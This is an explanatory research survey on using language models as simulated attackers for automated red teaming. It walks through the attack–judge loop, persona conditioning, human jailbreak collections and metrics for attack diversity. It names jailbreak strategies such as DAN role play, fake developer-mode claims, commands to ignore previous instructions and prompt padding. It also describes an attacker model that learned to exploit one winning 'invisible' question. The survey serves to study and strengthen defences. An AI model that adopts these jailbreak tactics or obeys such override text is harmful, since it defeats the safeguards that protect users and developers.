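# Can language models convincingly simulate diverse adversaries for automated red teaming?

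## What a simulated attacker is and what it must get right

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before an enemy does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. The computer security field took up the method, and later the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did too. An attack on a language model is usually just text, written to draw out an answer that the developer has tried to prevent, such as an insult, private data, or instructions for a crime.

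People can write such messages by hand, but this is slow and expensive. With *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 handwritten attacks for other researchers to study. Earlier that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had used a second language model to write the attacks. They argued that the cost of human labour had limited the number and variety of failures found.

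A separate concern was who sits on the red team. People look for the dangers they can imagine, so a team of similar people may miss the same ones. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, lists "who should participate" among the field's open questions. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's backgrounds influence which strategies they try and which risks they find. Together, the two concerns lead to the idea of a simulated attacker, in which one language model plays many different people. This would provide a varied red team for the cost of running a model, but whether it works depends largely on how success is defined.

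### The automated loop

As a harmless example, an online bookshop runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels, and the shop has instructed it never to give away an ending. A tester wants to know whether customers could get it to reveal one anyway.

1. The tester sets the goal and writes a seed prompt, the plain request without any disguise. Here it asks who killed the colonel.
2. The attacker model, a language model with instructions to get past the refusal, rewrites the seed prompt. Suppose it adds a claim that the writer is the publisher's copy editor and has to check the last chapter. Claims of this kind form one strategy family, the authority claims.
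3. The target model, which is the chatbot under test, answers. It declines, but lets slip that the culprit lives in the house.
4. The judge model compares the answer with the goal and gives a score, perhaps 4 out of 10.
5. The attacker model receives the answer and the score, and writes a revised message. The loop goes back to step 3, and ends when the judge gives a 10 or the tester's budget of attempts runs out.

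Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) survey the field in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* and find the same frame in a series of named methods that differ in their details. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, for example, the attacker model writes several drafts at once. A filter removes drafts that have strayed from the goal, the judge scores the target's answers to the rest, and the attacker bases its next drafts on only the best-scoring ones. Perez and colleagues also tried using the scores to train the attacker model to write better attacks from the start.

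The judge can be a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained on examples, or another large language model, and its mistakes affect the measured result. If the bookshop's judge counts "the culprit lives in the house" as a spoiler, the chatbot scores worse even though it hasn't changed. The usual summary number is the attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated per attack or per goal, and the two are easy to confuse. If the tester makes twenty attempts on each of ten novels, and one attempt per novel gets the ending, the ASR is 5% per attack and 100% per goal.

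Many rounds of the loop need not make a long conversation, either. Each revised message can open a fresh chat, in which case the target only ever faces a single-turn attack, made in one message. Or the attacker model can carry on in the same chat and build on what the target has already said, which makes the attack multi-turn. (Purpura and colleagues file both under "multi-turn", so it pays to check which one a study ran.)

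The loop automates only part of what a professional red team does. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) lists eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and the loop covers roughly the exploitation phase.

### Where the persona enters

Persona conditioning changes step 2. The attacker model gets a description of a person along with its instructions, and has to attack as that person would. In the bookshop example, the description might be of a fifteen-year-old with an essay due in the morning, or of a retired detective who likes to check other people's reasoning. The same seed prompt then becomes a plea from the fifteen-year-old or a professional discussion from the detective.

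Deng and colleagues use the persona at this rewriting step. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) uses it both here and earlier, when a separate model rewords the goal to suit the persona's circumstances before the attacker model begins. In both methods, the target receives only the finished message, not the persona description.

The judge that scores the attack in Morasso and colleagues' system doesn't receive the description either. It gets only the message and the answer, so the score doesn't measure whether a fifteen-year-old would write such a thing. Messages score well for getting the ending out, and if a message works better once it stops sounding fifteen, the loop will tend to keep the change. A persona is an instruction at the start of the process, so one has to check whether the final messages still fit it.

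Role-play attacks, an older kind of attack, also use a persona, but the message tells the *target* to adopt it. Purpura and colleagues give the example of DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character supposedly free of the chatbot's restrictions. In the bookshop example, the message would tell the chatbot to speak as a gossip who spoils every plot. In persona conditioning, the attacker model adopts the persona, which may never be revealed to the target. The two methods combine easily, since a simulated schoolboy can ask the chatbot to play the gossip. Morasso and colleagues include role play among the strategies they give their simulated people.

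### Success, diversity and fidelity

Work on simulated attackers often combines three claims: that the attacks succeed, that they vary, and that they resemble the attacks of real people (fidelity). These claims are independent, as the bookshop example illustrates.

Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 attempts by customers to learn a book's ending. Nearly all the customers just asked again, more crossly. A few said they had already read the book. Twenty succeeded. These logs are a human reference set, a collection of real attacks to compare with the simulated ones.

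An attacker model can be successful, diverse or realistic without being the other two. Suppose one model sends the copy-editor story in 1,000 different wordings, and 900 of them work. It succeeds often, but with a single idea that no customer in the logs ever had. A second model tries 1,000 separate ideas, such as a forged court order, a request for a sonnet and a question in Latin. Its attacks are diverse, but they all fail and don't resemble what the customers did. A third model crossly repeats its request in 950 attempts and claims to have read the book in the other 50, and only about 20 of the 1,000 succeed. It looks hopeless as a red team, but it simulates the shop's customers almost perfectly, because they were also uninventive and rarely succeeded.

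A faithful simulation is only as diverse as the people it simulates, so a simulation of the cross customers should be as monotonous as they are. Too much diversity makes it less faithful, just as too little does. A high diversity score is therefore not enough to show that a simulation has captured the variety of real people.

Experiments by Perez and colleagues show how far success and diversity can diverge. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a now very old DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the failure they looked for was an offensive reply. The attacker was the same underlying model with a different prompt. When they only had it continue a list of questions to ask someone, it produced half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a smaller classifier judged the reply offensive.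 They also penalized it for straying too far from its starting point, to keep it from settling on a single winning question. With the weakest penalty they tried, the success rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that it could draw offensive replies by asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

With a stronger penalty the attacker model did about as well as people, on the two scales that Perez and colleagues measured. Its questions were roughly as successful and as varied as a set of 2,598 questions from an earlier dataset, which paid human adversaries had written. One might stop there and say that the simulation had matched the humans. Yet 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against 19% at most for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the untrained one. Perez and colleagues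 also picked out the 100 phrases in machine-written questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of them never occur in the human messages. They conclude that manual and automatic red teaming find different failures and complement each other. That's a fair conclusion and a good reason to do both, but it is also evidence against fidelity. (Some of the gap may come from the setting, as the people had written their questions for other chatbots.)

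The same paper is an early example of conflating the claims. Perez and colleagues recommend their more varied methods for coverage and their more successful ones for "modeling adversarial users". Their measurements support only the first recommendation, since a hostile user may be nothing like a model that asks about invisibility four times out of five. Four years later, Morasso and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as exploring realistic scenarios, but none of their tests compares the attacks with a person's. They test whether the attacks succeed more often, whether there are more of them per goal, whether they vary in tactics, and whether they make good training data for defences.

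Part of the reason is practical. Measuring success requires a judge, and measuring diversity requires only the attacks themselves. Measuring fidelity requires a reference set of human attacks and a decision about which features have to match: the strategies, the skill with which people carry them out, or how often each strategy appears.

### Two reasons to simulate an attacker

How much this matters depends on why the tester is attacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write that safety evaluations serve "two intertwined goals": stress-testing the model in situations that hardly ever arise, and learning what it will do wrong in ordinary use and how often. A practitioner whom Deng and colleagues interviewed similarly distinguished deliberate attacks from problems that arise in everyday use.

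For the stress test, the tester wants the strongest attacker available, regardless of whom it resembles. If a question in Latin reveals the ending, the bookshop has a vulnerability, even if no customer has tried Latin yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test. Attacker models adapt over several turns, and at a budget of *n* attempts the target passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every one. This standard is hard to meet because the chance of failure grows with each attempt allowed. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts.

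Diversity matters because it makes attempts more independent. A hundred rewordings of the copy-editor story are not a hundred independent attempts, because whatever stops one will probably stop most of the others. Varied strategies are therefore valuable in a stress test because they find more weaknesses, while fidelity matters very little as long as the attack is within somebody's reach. Perez and colleagues insisted on well-formed natural language rather than strings of nonsense characters, partly because they wanted failures that users might actually run into.

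Unlike stress testing, estimating how many failures real users will cause requires the failure rate for each kind of message, weighted by how often people send it. Suppose that of every 100,000 customers, one tries the copy-editor story, which works nine times in ten, while 5,000 ask again crossly, which works one time in fifty. The copy-editor story would reveal about one ending, and the cross requests about a hundred. A stress test would rank the copy-editor story higher, which is right for its purpose, but an attacker model with a high success rate and no fidelity to real users gives a meaningless estimate of the failures they will cause.

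Williams and colleagues have evidence of how badly predictions can fail when the weights are wrong. They wanted to predict, before the release of a new model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. One method replayed a representative sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next answer. The other used prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases of disallowed content, the real rate went on to change by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while the selected prompts did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance.

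Thirteen cases are not many, but the result is interesting here because the difficult prompts also came from real conversations. OpenAI could still learn almost nothing from them about the direction of change, because nobody had chosen them to be typical. Similarly, a simulated attacker's messages could each pass for human and still, as a set, be unrepresentative of real attacks.

Replay can miss very rare behaviours. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, puts the limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. The company still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for anything rarer. The GPT-5.5 system card reports results for challenging and representative prompts separately because OpenAI now treats them as different measurements.

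Real conversations forecast real use much better than simulated ones, but there are still two reasons to simulate users. A new product has no logs to replay, and replay, as Williams and colleagues ran it, regenerates only a single answer, so it can't show how a person would have persisted after a refusal. OpenAI reports testing its GPT-5.4 Thinking model with simulated adversarial users in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. To estimate the rate of harm among real users from such conversations, one would have to know that the simulated users press as hard as real people do and give up as soon.

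## What human attackers do

A faithful simulation of attackers has to match how real attackers behave. Researchers have studied human attackers by collecting the attacks that people post online, searching the logs of ordinary chatbots, holding a competition, hiring crowdworkers and interviewing enthusiasts. The people in these studies vary widely in their methods and motives.

### Which strategies people use

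Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began to post jailbreaks, messages that get a model past its restrictions. Many are templates to which anyone can attach a question. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, based mostly on tags that users had added.

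To sort these prompts, they measured the edit distance between every pair (the number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other) and used an algorithm to put similar ones together, which produced 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The popular templates fell into eleven larger groups, which lasted around 200 days and involved about two dozen accounts each.

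The oldest and most widespread of the eleven uses the role-play character DAN. In another, the attacker tells ChatGPT that it is running in a special developer mode, which is a kind of authority claim. In others, attackers set up two characters who contradict each other, describe an imaginary computer, present the conversation as an exception to the usual rules, or ask for the answer as a story. Many templates combine several of these ideas, which makes them long. The average jailbreak ran to 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt from the same sources.

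Comparing wording finds copied prompts rather than shared ideas, so the 131 groups aren't a count of strategies. Two people who independently invent the same role play will end up in different groups, and a DAN template with a new trick in the middle will stay with the other DANs. The apparent pattern of a few hits and a long tail of failures may therefore not hold for strategies.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) comes closer to counting distinct ideas, and it includes people who never posted a jailbreak. It uses two public collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the user messages that got a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training, about 16,850 in all. They read some 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for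 these tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.

The most common themes are again role play and fictional characters, along with coded language and requests disguised as another kind of text, such as a play script. But no tactic dominates, because the top 20 clusters make up only a small fraction of the total. Rare tactics often appear in the same message as common ones, such as a fictional justification, which suggests that part of the variety comes from superficial additions to a few familiar ideas.

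The figure of 5,688 also depends on a broad definition of a tactic. The original list of 35 includes asking politely, and one example of a distracting instruction is a request for a very long story with plenty of dialogue. Nobody had asked these users to attack anything, and many of the examples seem to come from people who wanted erotica or an offensive joke and described it in detail. Whether these users are adversaries is debatable, but a developer who wants to block the material still has to deal with them.

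*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that these users employ a richer set of tactics than automated attackers do. It reports 162 clusters for PAIR, a basic form of the automated loop, and 149 for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, but those counts come from about 400 attacks each, against nearly 17,000 human messages. Per hundred messages, the humans have 34 clusters and PAIR has 41. That comparison isn't fair either, since new clusters get rarer as a collection grows. A fair one would count the clusters in 400 human messages drawn at random. The number of tactics per message is more informative because it doesn't depend on sample size, and it is higher for the human messages, at 6.3, than for the three automated methods the researchers examined, which range from 3.9 to 4.7.

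A third collection comes from a contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which offered $37,500 in prizes and received more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people in more than 50 countries. Each of the ten challenges imitated an application, such as a translation bot, and contestants had to make it print a fixed taunt or reveal a hidden key. They could choose among three models, all long obsolete: GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL. Contestants solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

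Schulhoff and colleagues list 29 techniques and had GPT-4 sort a sample of 1,000 prompts among them (its labels matched their own about 75% of the time). Almost every prompt contained a plain instruction or a combination of instructions. After those, they name commands to ignore the previous instructions as the most common technique in their text, but a different one in a chart caption. Neither is role play, which makes sense because developers don't train a translation bot to refuse a harmless taunt, so attackers have little need for a fictional pretext. People choose strategies based on the obstacles they face, so a simulation that has learned from one collection of prompts may misrepresent attackers with another goal.

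### How they work, and how well

Collections of prompts contain little information about the people who wrote them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professional security testers, researchers, artists, students and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

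Most of these attackers targeted models out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what the models might do if nobody tested them in public. They relied on intuition and trial and error. One described the work as hacking at something "with a machete", and another compared the exchange of ideas on Twitter to improvised comedy, with everyone playing variations on the same joke. Most kept no systematic record of what they had tried, though many felt they should. The non-professionals generally spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it.

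Inie and colleagues drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. Some change the language of the request, for example by putting it into computer code. Others use persuasion, imaginary worlds or fiction. The rest are practical tricks like asking again in the hope of a different answer. In one multi-turn example, a participant wanted the model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips, so he began by asking how he could own more paper clips and raised the quantity with every message. When a conversation went wrong, people could start a new one or go back to an earlier point. One participant kept pressing undo to remove the werewolves that sometimes appeared in their stories. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting how many participants used each method, so their list shows the range of human methods but not the frequencies that a simulation would have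 to match.

People get no score, unlike the attacker model in the automated loop. They decide for themselves when an answer is good enough. They lose interest, copy a friend's idea, or drift towards something funnier than what they set out to do. An attacker model that methodically improves its best draft might find more weaknesses, but it doesn't behave much like Inie and colleagues' participants.

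Skill and effort also vary widely. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 American crowdworkers and let them choose their own topics and tactics. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. When the researchers estimated individual ability with a statistical model, some workers were clearly better than average at drawing harmful answers from the early Anthropic models, and others were clearly worse. Some hardly tried. Most worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations and so had a financial reason to work quickly. A few sent the same request for an insult over and over, changing the group and the first letter each time.

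Public sharing is similarly lopsided. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, 632 posted only one. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they appeared. Shen and colleagues infer that most of these users are amateurs. That is plausible, but they counted posts rather than attempts, so someone who posted only once may have been attacking chatbots for months.

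The user study in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), as summarized in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, had 92 people of varied backgrounds write jailbreaks. Participants with no computing training could write effective ones, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. A realistic simulated novice would therefore succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

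Human attackers also make mistakes that look strange. On some topics, such as political lobbying, the models that Shen and colleagues tested answered most forbidden questions without any jailbreak, and adding one sometimes lowered the success rate. Shen and colleagues attribute this mainly to badly designed templates that provoked a refusal. Tuning an attacker model for success will tend to remove such mistakes.

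It is hard to say how often human attackers succeed, because the rate depends on whether their drafts are counted. In the HackAPrompt contest, 7.7% of the 560,161 attempts on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that contestants formally submitted. The practice page recorded drafts, whereas the submissions were mostly finished work. Jailbreaks that people post are also closer to finished work, and *WildTeaming at Scale* filtered out every message that failed against its small test model. A simulated attacker that fails nine times in ten may therefore look weak compared with these collections but still be about as good as a person who is practising.

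Success rates also depend on the judges' standards. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. When reviewers read a sample of the conversations, their verdicts agreed only moderately with the attackers'. Even after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

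Persistence is even harder to measure, because it depends so much on what the organizers ask for. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns, and most conversations lasted between one and four. A Google DeepMind study encouraged participants to continue for 10 to 15 turns, and the average was 16.4. Neither study shows when a person with a private motive would give up. *WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't show this either, because it excluded all conversations longer than one turn.

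### Whether background changes what people find

The case for giving an attacker model many personas assumes that different people attack differently. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 115 of their crowdworkers about traits such as age, ethnicity and education, but they couldn't test this assumption because the survey was anonymous and they couldn't link the answers to the attacks.

*STAR*, a DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a company chatbot in January 2024. Computer-generated instructions for each conversation specified the rule that the chatbot should break, how hard to push and what sort of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, by race, gender or both. Half of the attacks on a group came from its own members. The researchers expected members to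 know the relevant stereotypes better, and so to write attacks that looked more like those of real bigots.

They found no significant difference in success between members and outsiders. However, when annotators judged the conversations, those from the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for outsiders. The gap for stereotypes was small and could easily be due to chance. For the two rules together, the rate was 45% for members, while the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Annotators from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

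This raises a doubt about persona conditioning, which usually gives a persona to the attacker and none to the judge. If background mattered only for judging, the judge should have the persona instead. But the result is narrow, because the instructions told everyone which rule to break and which group to target, leaving much less room for a person's background to influence the attack. Members and outsiders could also have succeeded equally often with quite different attacks, which a comparison of success rates can't detect. It also can't test the researchers' original idea that members write more realistic attacks.

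Companies are acting on the remaining hypothesis, which is reasonable but has little direct evidence. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that brings in universities, outside researchers and regional experts to identify new risks.

### Why no collection represents everyone

The way researchers gather attacks has a large effect on what the attacks look like, which makes it a problem to compare every simulation with the largest human reference set. The HackAPrompt contest is an unusually clear example. Its organizers expected contestants to favour GPT-3, which was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT, but GPT-3 received about 56,000 practice attempts, compared with 228,000 for FLAN-T5-XXL and 277,000 for ChatGPT. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to a separate cash prize for beating FLAN-T5-XXL and a rule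 that doubled the points for beating ChatGPT.

The contest rules also led to a new technique. ChatGPT tended to add text after the winning phrase, which disqualified the answer, so contestants padded their messages until the model had room for only that phrase. Someone seeking a dangerous recipe would have little reason to use this technique.

The topics differ just as much. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of 3,000 to 4,000 conversations from four sources: Anthropic's crowdworkers, a public red-teaming event at the hacker convention DEF CON, their own participants, and ordinary users who had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They used an algorithm to group the conversations into 20 clusters by content. The shares below, for five of the clusters, are calculated from their counts.

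| Content of the conversation | Anthropic crowdworkers | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |

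STAR's participants concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. The other two groups of attackers had much more freedom, and they differed from each other in the subjects they chose. None of the three groups often raised the subject that ordinary users complained about most. The last column needs some caution because a person who flags a bad answer may not be attacking anything, but it is the only column that doesn't come from an exercise. The clusters describe only subject matter, so two sources could match on every row and use entirely different methods.

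Collections also go out of date. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that their 2022 collection lacked attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character, though their own staff had found that these worked. Within months of ChatGPT's release, this was the best-known jailbreak on the internet, because one person had posted the idea and thousands could copy it. The original DAN template stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models. When Shen and colleagues tried their jailbreaks on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. A simulated attacker that still opens with DAN in 2026 might therefore match the most famous human reference set but resemble hardly any current attackers.

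Widespread copying also makes attacks hard to count. If a thousand people paste the same template, that can reasonably count as a thousand attacks or as one idea. The first count is better for predicting what a chatbot will face next week, and the second is better for listing the weaknesses people have found. Public collections don't provide the first count, because they contain what people chose to post, not how often anyone used it.

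The attackers who matter most, those who mean harm, are probably the hardest to find. Inie and colleagues' participants all described their intentions as harmless, and the researchers defined red teaming partly by its lack of malice. Contestants and crowdworkers were doing what organizers had invited them to do. Some posted templates and chat logs may well come from people who meant harm, but it is seldom clear from the text what someone planned to do with the answer. AI companies publish threat reports about malicious accounts they have caught, but these are biased towards people who were careless or active enough to be noticed.

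Shen and colleagues observed one group of more secretive attackers. A family of templates they shared took 109 days to get from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, far longer than usual. According to the comments, this was because the people sharing it had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. The researchers could study this group only because it used Discord servers they could join. Someone who works alone and shares nothing would not have appeared in their data.

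## How the variety of attacks is measured

To check whether an attacker model varies its attacks as people do, researchers have to summarize thousands of messages in a few numbers. Red-teaming studies usually take these measures from research on text generation or from ecology, where biologists have long measured the diversity of species. A set of attacks can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another, mainly because attacks can differ in several ways at once.

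### Four levels of variation

In the bookshop example, suppose two messages claim to come from the publisher's copy editor, one curt and the other long and rambling. They differ only in wording. A third claims to come from a lawyer who needs the ending for a plagiarism case. Its meaning is different, but its strategy is the same because it also claims authority. A fourth asks the chatbot to rewrite the last chapter as a play, which is a different strategy. Asking about another novel in any of the four messages would change the goal.

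Calling a set of attacks "diverse" means little without saying at which level they vary, because variety at one level is poor evidence of variety at another. An attacker model that pastes the titles of a thousand novels into one template produces attacks with a thousand goals but a single strategy. A thousand versions of the copy-editor story vary only in wording.

### Wording

The most common measure of wording is Self-BLEU. BLEU is an older score from machine translation, and it measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a benchmark for text generators, used each generated text in turn as the one to test and all the others as the references:

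Self-BLEU(*V*) = the average, over every text *t* in the set *V*, of BLEU(*t*, the rest of *V*)

A Self-BLEU score near 1 means the texts repeat each other, and a score near 0 means they share almost no sequences. Some studies report 1 − Self-BLEU instead, so that a higher score means more diversity.

Both versions of the score depend on the length of the word sequences compared. In *Texygen*'s results, a generator called SeqGAN has a Self-BLEU of 0.95 with sequences of up to two words and 0.49 with sequences of up to five. Deng and colleagues compare only single words when scoring their persona-conditioned attacks, so word order has no effect, and two unrelated prompts overlap whenever both contain "the" or "how".

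Self-BLEU is good at detecting stock phrases and copied templates, such as the DAN jailbreak prompt. It doesn't detect when attacks paraphrase the same idea. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) shows this weakness in similar measures. Crowdworkers wrote sets of texts that all varied in form, but only some of the sets also varied in content. Measures based on word sequences gave both kinds of set nearly the maximum score, so they couldn't make the distinction a red team most needs, between many ideas and one idea in many wordings.

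Wording-based measures can also fail on low-quality text. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that their accuracy fell below 40% on such text, while content-based measures stayed accurate. This matters for red teaming because attacks are often full of misspellings and code, and an attacker model that had degenerated into producing random strings would score as highly diverse on Self-BLEU.

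### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If each list is an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of attacks:

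mean pairwise cosine distance = the average, over all pairs *i* and *j*, of 1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of attack *i*. The measure can place two paraphrases close together, which Self-BLEU can't, but an average over pairs doesn't show how the attacks are arranged. Suppose 500 attacks are copies of one template and 500 are copies of another, and the embeddings of the two templates are at right angles. Half of all pairs have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.5. A thousand different attacks, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, would have the same mean.

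Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that tells these cases apart. It starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of attacks, where each attack has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by the number of attacks, *n*, and taking its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on gives a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

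Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is an effective number of different attacks. It is 1 if all the attacks are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. The two-template set scores 2, and the thousand evenly spaced attacks score about 63. Another advantage of the Vendi score is that it doubles when the number of completely distinct ideas doubles, whereas average distance rises by less each time, from 0.5 for two equally common ideas to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

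The Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarity table it is computed from. If the embeddings treat a lawyer and a copy editor as unrelated, the same authority claim made by each will count as two ideas. Friedman and Dieng also say that the score should be paired with a quality measure, because a set of unrelated failures can score as high as a set of unrelated successes.

Until recently there was little evidence about which of these measures works best. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly by diversity. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the correct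 order dropped to roughly half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. For general use they recommend Graph Entropy first, then the Vendi score. The ranking of measures might be different for long jailbreaks full of fiction and instructions than for single encyclopedia sentences.

Changing the embedding model also changed the results. With a small model called MiniLM, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and their evenness. With Qwen3 it was reasonable at both, and with E5 it was strong on evenness but weak on number. A fourth model, which represents writing style, couldn't detect variety of meaning at all. Scores from different embedding models are therefore hard to compare, and red-teaming studies use different ones. Deng and colleagues use MiniLM, while *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses bge-large.

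### Strategy and goal

Measures of strategy begin with labels. Someone, usually another language model, assigns each attack to a family such as role play or authority claims. If *p*ᵢ is the share of attacks in family *i* and there are *k* families, the normalized entropy is:

normalized entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ÷ ln *k*

Normalized entropy runs from 0, when every attack belongs to one family, to 1, when all families are equally common. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents with hidden instructions, uses entropy to measure the variety of the vulnerabilities it confirms, grouped by consequence, by attack method and by where the instructions were hidden. It also uses the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², which is the chance that two attacks drawn at random belong to different categories. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the most common categories, so this index is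 a good check on whether a few easy exploits dominate.

A closely related score measures how far a mix is from perfectly even:

chi-square distance from uniform = Σ (*p*ᵢ − 1/*k*)² ÷ (1/*k*) = *k* Σ *p*ᵢ² − 1

It is 0 for an even mix and *k* − 1 when all attacks belong to one family. As the second form shows, it contains the same information as the Gini-Simpson index, so the two rank attackers in the same order for a fixed list of families.

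All three scores depend on how the list divides up techniques. Splitting role play into five subtypes, for example, changes every score even though the attacks stay the same. The labels can also be crude. Tava compares each successful attack with seven short descriptions in embedding space and gives it the label of the nearest one, or "Other" if none is close. A message that combines techniques still gets only one label, which could lose a lot of information about human attacks, since people often combine several techniques in one message.

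A grid can cover strategies and goals together. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, cross 14 categories of harm, such as defamation and privacy, with 11 attack styles, such as slang and hypotheticals. This makes 154 cells, and the score is simple:

coverage = number of cells with at least one attack ÷ total number of cells

Coverage is easy to understand and shows exactly what is missing, but it doesn't measure how often each kind of attack appears. If 9,847 of 10,000 attacks fall into one cell and the other 153 each fill one of the remaining 153 cells, coverage is 100%. A filled cell also may not hold a working attack. Against Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, Wang and colleagues' seed prompts filled 12% of the cells. Going by their scores, the judge gave the best attack in each of those cells, on average, about a 12% chance of having drawn an unsafe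 answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the QD-Score, which adds up the judge's scores for the best attack in every cell.

They object to embedding distances because distant embeddings don't guarantee different attack styles. Their results give this some support. On three target models, GFlowNets, a training method that seeks out varied embeddings, covered 74% to 80% of the grid, while their own method covered 96% to 98%. But they had trained their attackers to fill this grid, so their higher coverage is unsurprising.

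The attackers might also have merely learned the quirks of the judge that labelled their styles, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the attacks. Their method's QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but remained the highest. This suggests that the method's lead didn't depend on the first judge's quirks. However, the second judge used the same list of eleven styles, so this check couldn't detect styles missing from the list.

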